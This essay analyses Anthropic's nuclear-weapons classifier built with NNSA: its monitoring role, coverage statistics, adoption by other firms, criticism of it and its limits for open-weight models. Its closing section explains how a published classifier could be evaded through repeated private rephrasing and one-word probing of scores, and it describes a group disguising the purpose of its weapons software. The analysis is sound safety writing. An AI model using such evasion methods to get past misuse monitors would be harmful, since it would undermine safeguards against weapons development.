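Anthropic's stricter safeguards, called the ASL-3 standard, use two kinds of classifier. Some block dangerous requests in real time, and more powerful ones examine conversations afterwards for signs that someone is trying to get past the first set. The nuclear classifier seems closer to the second kind. It can label conversations in real time, but evidence from August 2025 suggests that Anthropic used the labels to choose which conversations to review.

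Monitoring does not interrupt harmless users or alert dishonest ones. A dishonest user whose question is blocked knows to rephrase it, but may go on to reveal more if the question is flagged without their knowledge.

The classifier is much less likely to catch any one concerning conversation if it monitors only part of the traffic. If it saw 20% of conversations, an invented figure, it would catch about 19% of concerning ones instead of 94.8%. But a weapons project would involve more than one conversation, and over 20 concerning conversations the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.81^20, or about 98.5%. This assumes that Anthropic samples each conversation independently and that the classifier's misses are random. The misses may not be random, since someone whose way of writing evades the classifier once will probably evade it again.

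Anthropic has not said what it does once a review confirms that the classifier flagged a conversation correctly. In the cases described in its September 2026 report, it banned the accounts and shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. It would presumably do the same here. Synthetic data kept users' conversations away from NNSA while Anthropic and NNSA built the classifier, but a flagged conversation could still reach the government.

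### Developments since August 2025

Anthropic does not appear to have published new figures for the classifier since the announcement, or to have said whether it now covers all traffic. The models it monitors have changed several times since then. A newer model might answer a question that the 2025 models could not, and people now give Claude long tasks to carry out on its own, which are quite different from the short prompts in the test.

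The September 2026 report covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, which include biology and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so it would probably have included a serious nuclear case unless secrecy or an investigation prevented it. The absence of such a case is mild evidence that the classifier had not caught a serious nuclear weapons project, but it doesn't show whether there was one to catch.

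Anthropic also says in the report that it recently launched classifiers to detect and block traffic about high-yield explosives and weapons development. It presents them as a response to conventional weapons cases and doesn't explain how they relate to the nuclear classifier.

Keeping the indicators up to date requires NNSA's help, which the government's dispute with Anthropic has put in doubt. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that the White House approved an arrangement for the National Security Agency to keep receiving Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's ban. Nobody has announced a similar arrangement for NNSA. Without one, the existing classifier would keep running, but with indicators drawn from tests of models that are now old.

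### Sharing with other companies

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

Copying the software may well be easy, but a developer would also need NNSA's permission to use the list, test prompts that suit its own users, and a process and staff to review flags. A large company could manage all of this, but a small one might find that the review costs far more than the classifier.

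No other company appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or one based on NNSA's list, and the Frontier Model Forum's publications don't mention any adoption. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (December 2025) lists workstreams on biology, cyber threats, security and safety frameworks but none on nuclear risk, though the Forum has since added one. The Forum's *Publications* page, with entries up to 31 July 2026, lists only one nuclear paper.

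That paper, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), is mostly about theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities. It draws on workshops that the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. The experts there focused on these threats because they found it hard to make progress on the question of weapons development without classified information. They considered access to material, not knowledge, the main obstacle for an attacker, and the paper suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than testing AI models.

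The classifier may therefore miss someone planning a theft, who would ask about buildings, staff and transport and might never type anything that sounds like weapons development. NNSA and Anthropic have not said publicly whether NNSA's indicators cover such questions.

The paper mentions classifiers only briefly, as one safeguard that companies could apply, and describes them as a way to "flag keywords". That description understates Anthropic's approach. Its classifier is meant to distinguish discussion of the news from work on a weapon, although the Middle East episode shows that it sometimes fails to.

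Other companies may have adopted the approach privately. Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about dangerous capabilities, including nuclear ones, so they could have shared the approach that way. The Forum also says it will publish nuclear-related material only after careful expert review. But a company with a nuclear safeguard has little reason to hide that it has one, since Anthropic disclosed its own without revealing the indicators.

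The Forum's reach is limited in any case. In December 2025 its board had nobody from xAI or any Chinese developer.

### Heidy Khlaaf's objections

The best-known criticism came from Heidy Khlaaf in the Wired article. Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry. She called Anthropic's promise security theatre, arguing mainly that a language model depends on its training data. If Anthropic never trained Claude on sensitive nuclear material, Claude would have no secrets to reveal, so NNSA's failure to extract any would not show that its questions were good. She thought that indicators based on such a test and on common nuclear knowledge would fall well short of a real safeguard. She also said the science did not support the assumption that nuclear abilities would emerge in a model without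 further training.

Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is meant to prepare for future risks. Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, did not find current models very worrying in most cases, but he thought some prudence was reasonable because nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years.

Khlaaf is right that a red team's failure to find anything doesn't prove its questions were thorough. NNSA hasn't said what it found, so outsiders can't tell whether this criticism applies. Her argument is less convincing as a reason to think the danger is imaginary. In the Nth Country Experiment, physicists produced a credible design from public sources, so a model would not need secret training data to be of some use to people like them. The classifier's usefulness also doesn't depend on Claude's ability to help, because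 a user who keeps asking how to make a weapon is worth noticing even if every answer is wrong.

In one case from Anthropic's later report, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and hid what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The case shows that weapons programmes do use commercial chatbots, which makes Anthropic's precaution look more reasonable than it did in October 2025. But the group mostly wanted help with ordinary software engineering. If a nuclear programme wanted the same, its conversations might contain very little nuclear physics, which would strengthen Khlaaf's complaint about indicators built on common nuclear knowledge.

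She also questioned whether largely unregulated AI companies, which want more data to train their models, should get access to some of the government's most sensitive information through partnerships like this one.

The classifier gives little reason for that worry. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic received an unclassified list, some example prompts, comments on its results and high-level metrics, while the classified material stayed with NNSA. The worry applies more to the department's other dealings with AI companies, such as OpenAI's cleared researchers reviewing work at the national laboratories, or the Genesis Mission's instruction to share federal data with industry. A successful safety project could make officials more relaxed about those arrangements, though nothing suggests that this one has.

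In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf also argues more broadly that Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the harm its models do now. The September 2026 report partly supports her, since it lists many cases of spying, fraud and surveillance but no nuclear case. Still, developing a list of indicators and a few hundred prompts probably took little effort away from fighting fraud.

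### Why it does not protect open-weight models

The classifier protects Claude because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, so Anthropic can examine conversations and close accounts. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account for the developer to close, and could remove any classifier the developer supplied.

Anthropic ran into this limit in one of its 2026 cases. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to help build a system for monitoring the country's mobile phones. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on local computers with a local model, so the ban had no effect on it. The group in Yemen had also built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude.

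Companies that host open-weight models for customers could run a classifier on their own servers, much as Anthropic does. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, describes a ready-made open-weight safety classifier whose rules prohibit designing nuclear or radiological weapons. That rule is a single line in a list that also covers fraud, malware and self-harm, so it is no substitute for indicators written by weapons specialists. The classifier would still catch crude requests from people who use a hosted service because they can't run a large model themselves.

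NNSA and Anthropic could not safely publish their own classifier for hosts to use. Anyone with a copy could try phrasings in private until one got through. If the classifier missed 5.2% of concerning prompts at random, this would take about 19 attempts on average, with no risk of losing an account. A patient user could also work out many of the indicators by changing one word at a time and watching the score. NNSA could share the classifier under contract with a few large hosting companies, but a government or a well-funded group would not need a host because it would have its own computers.
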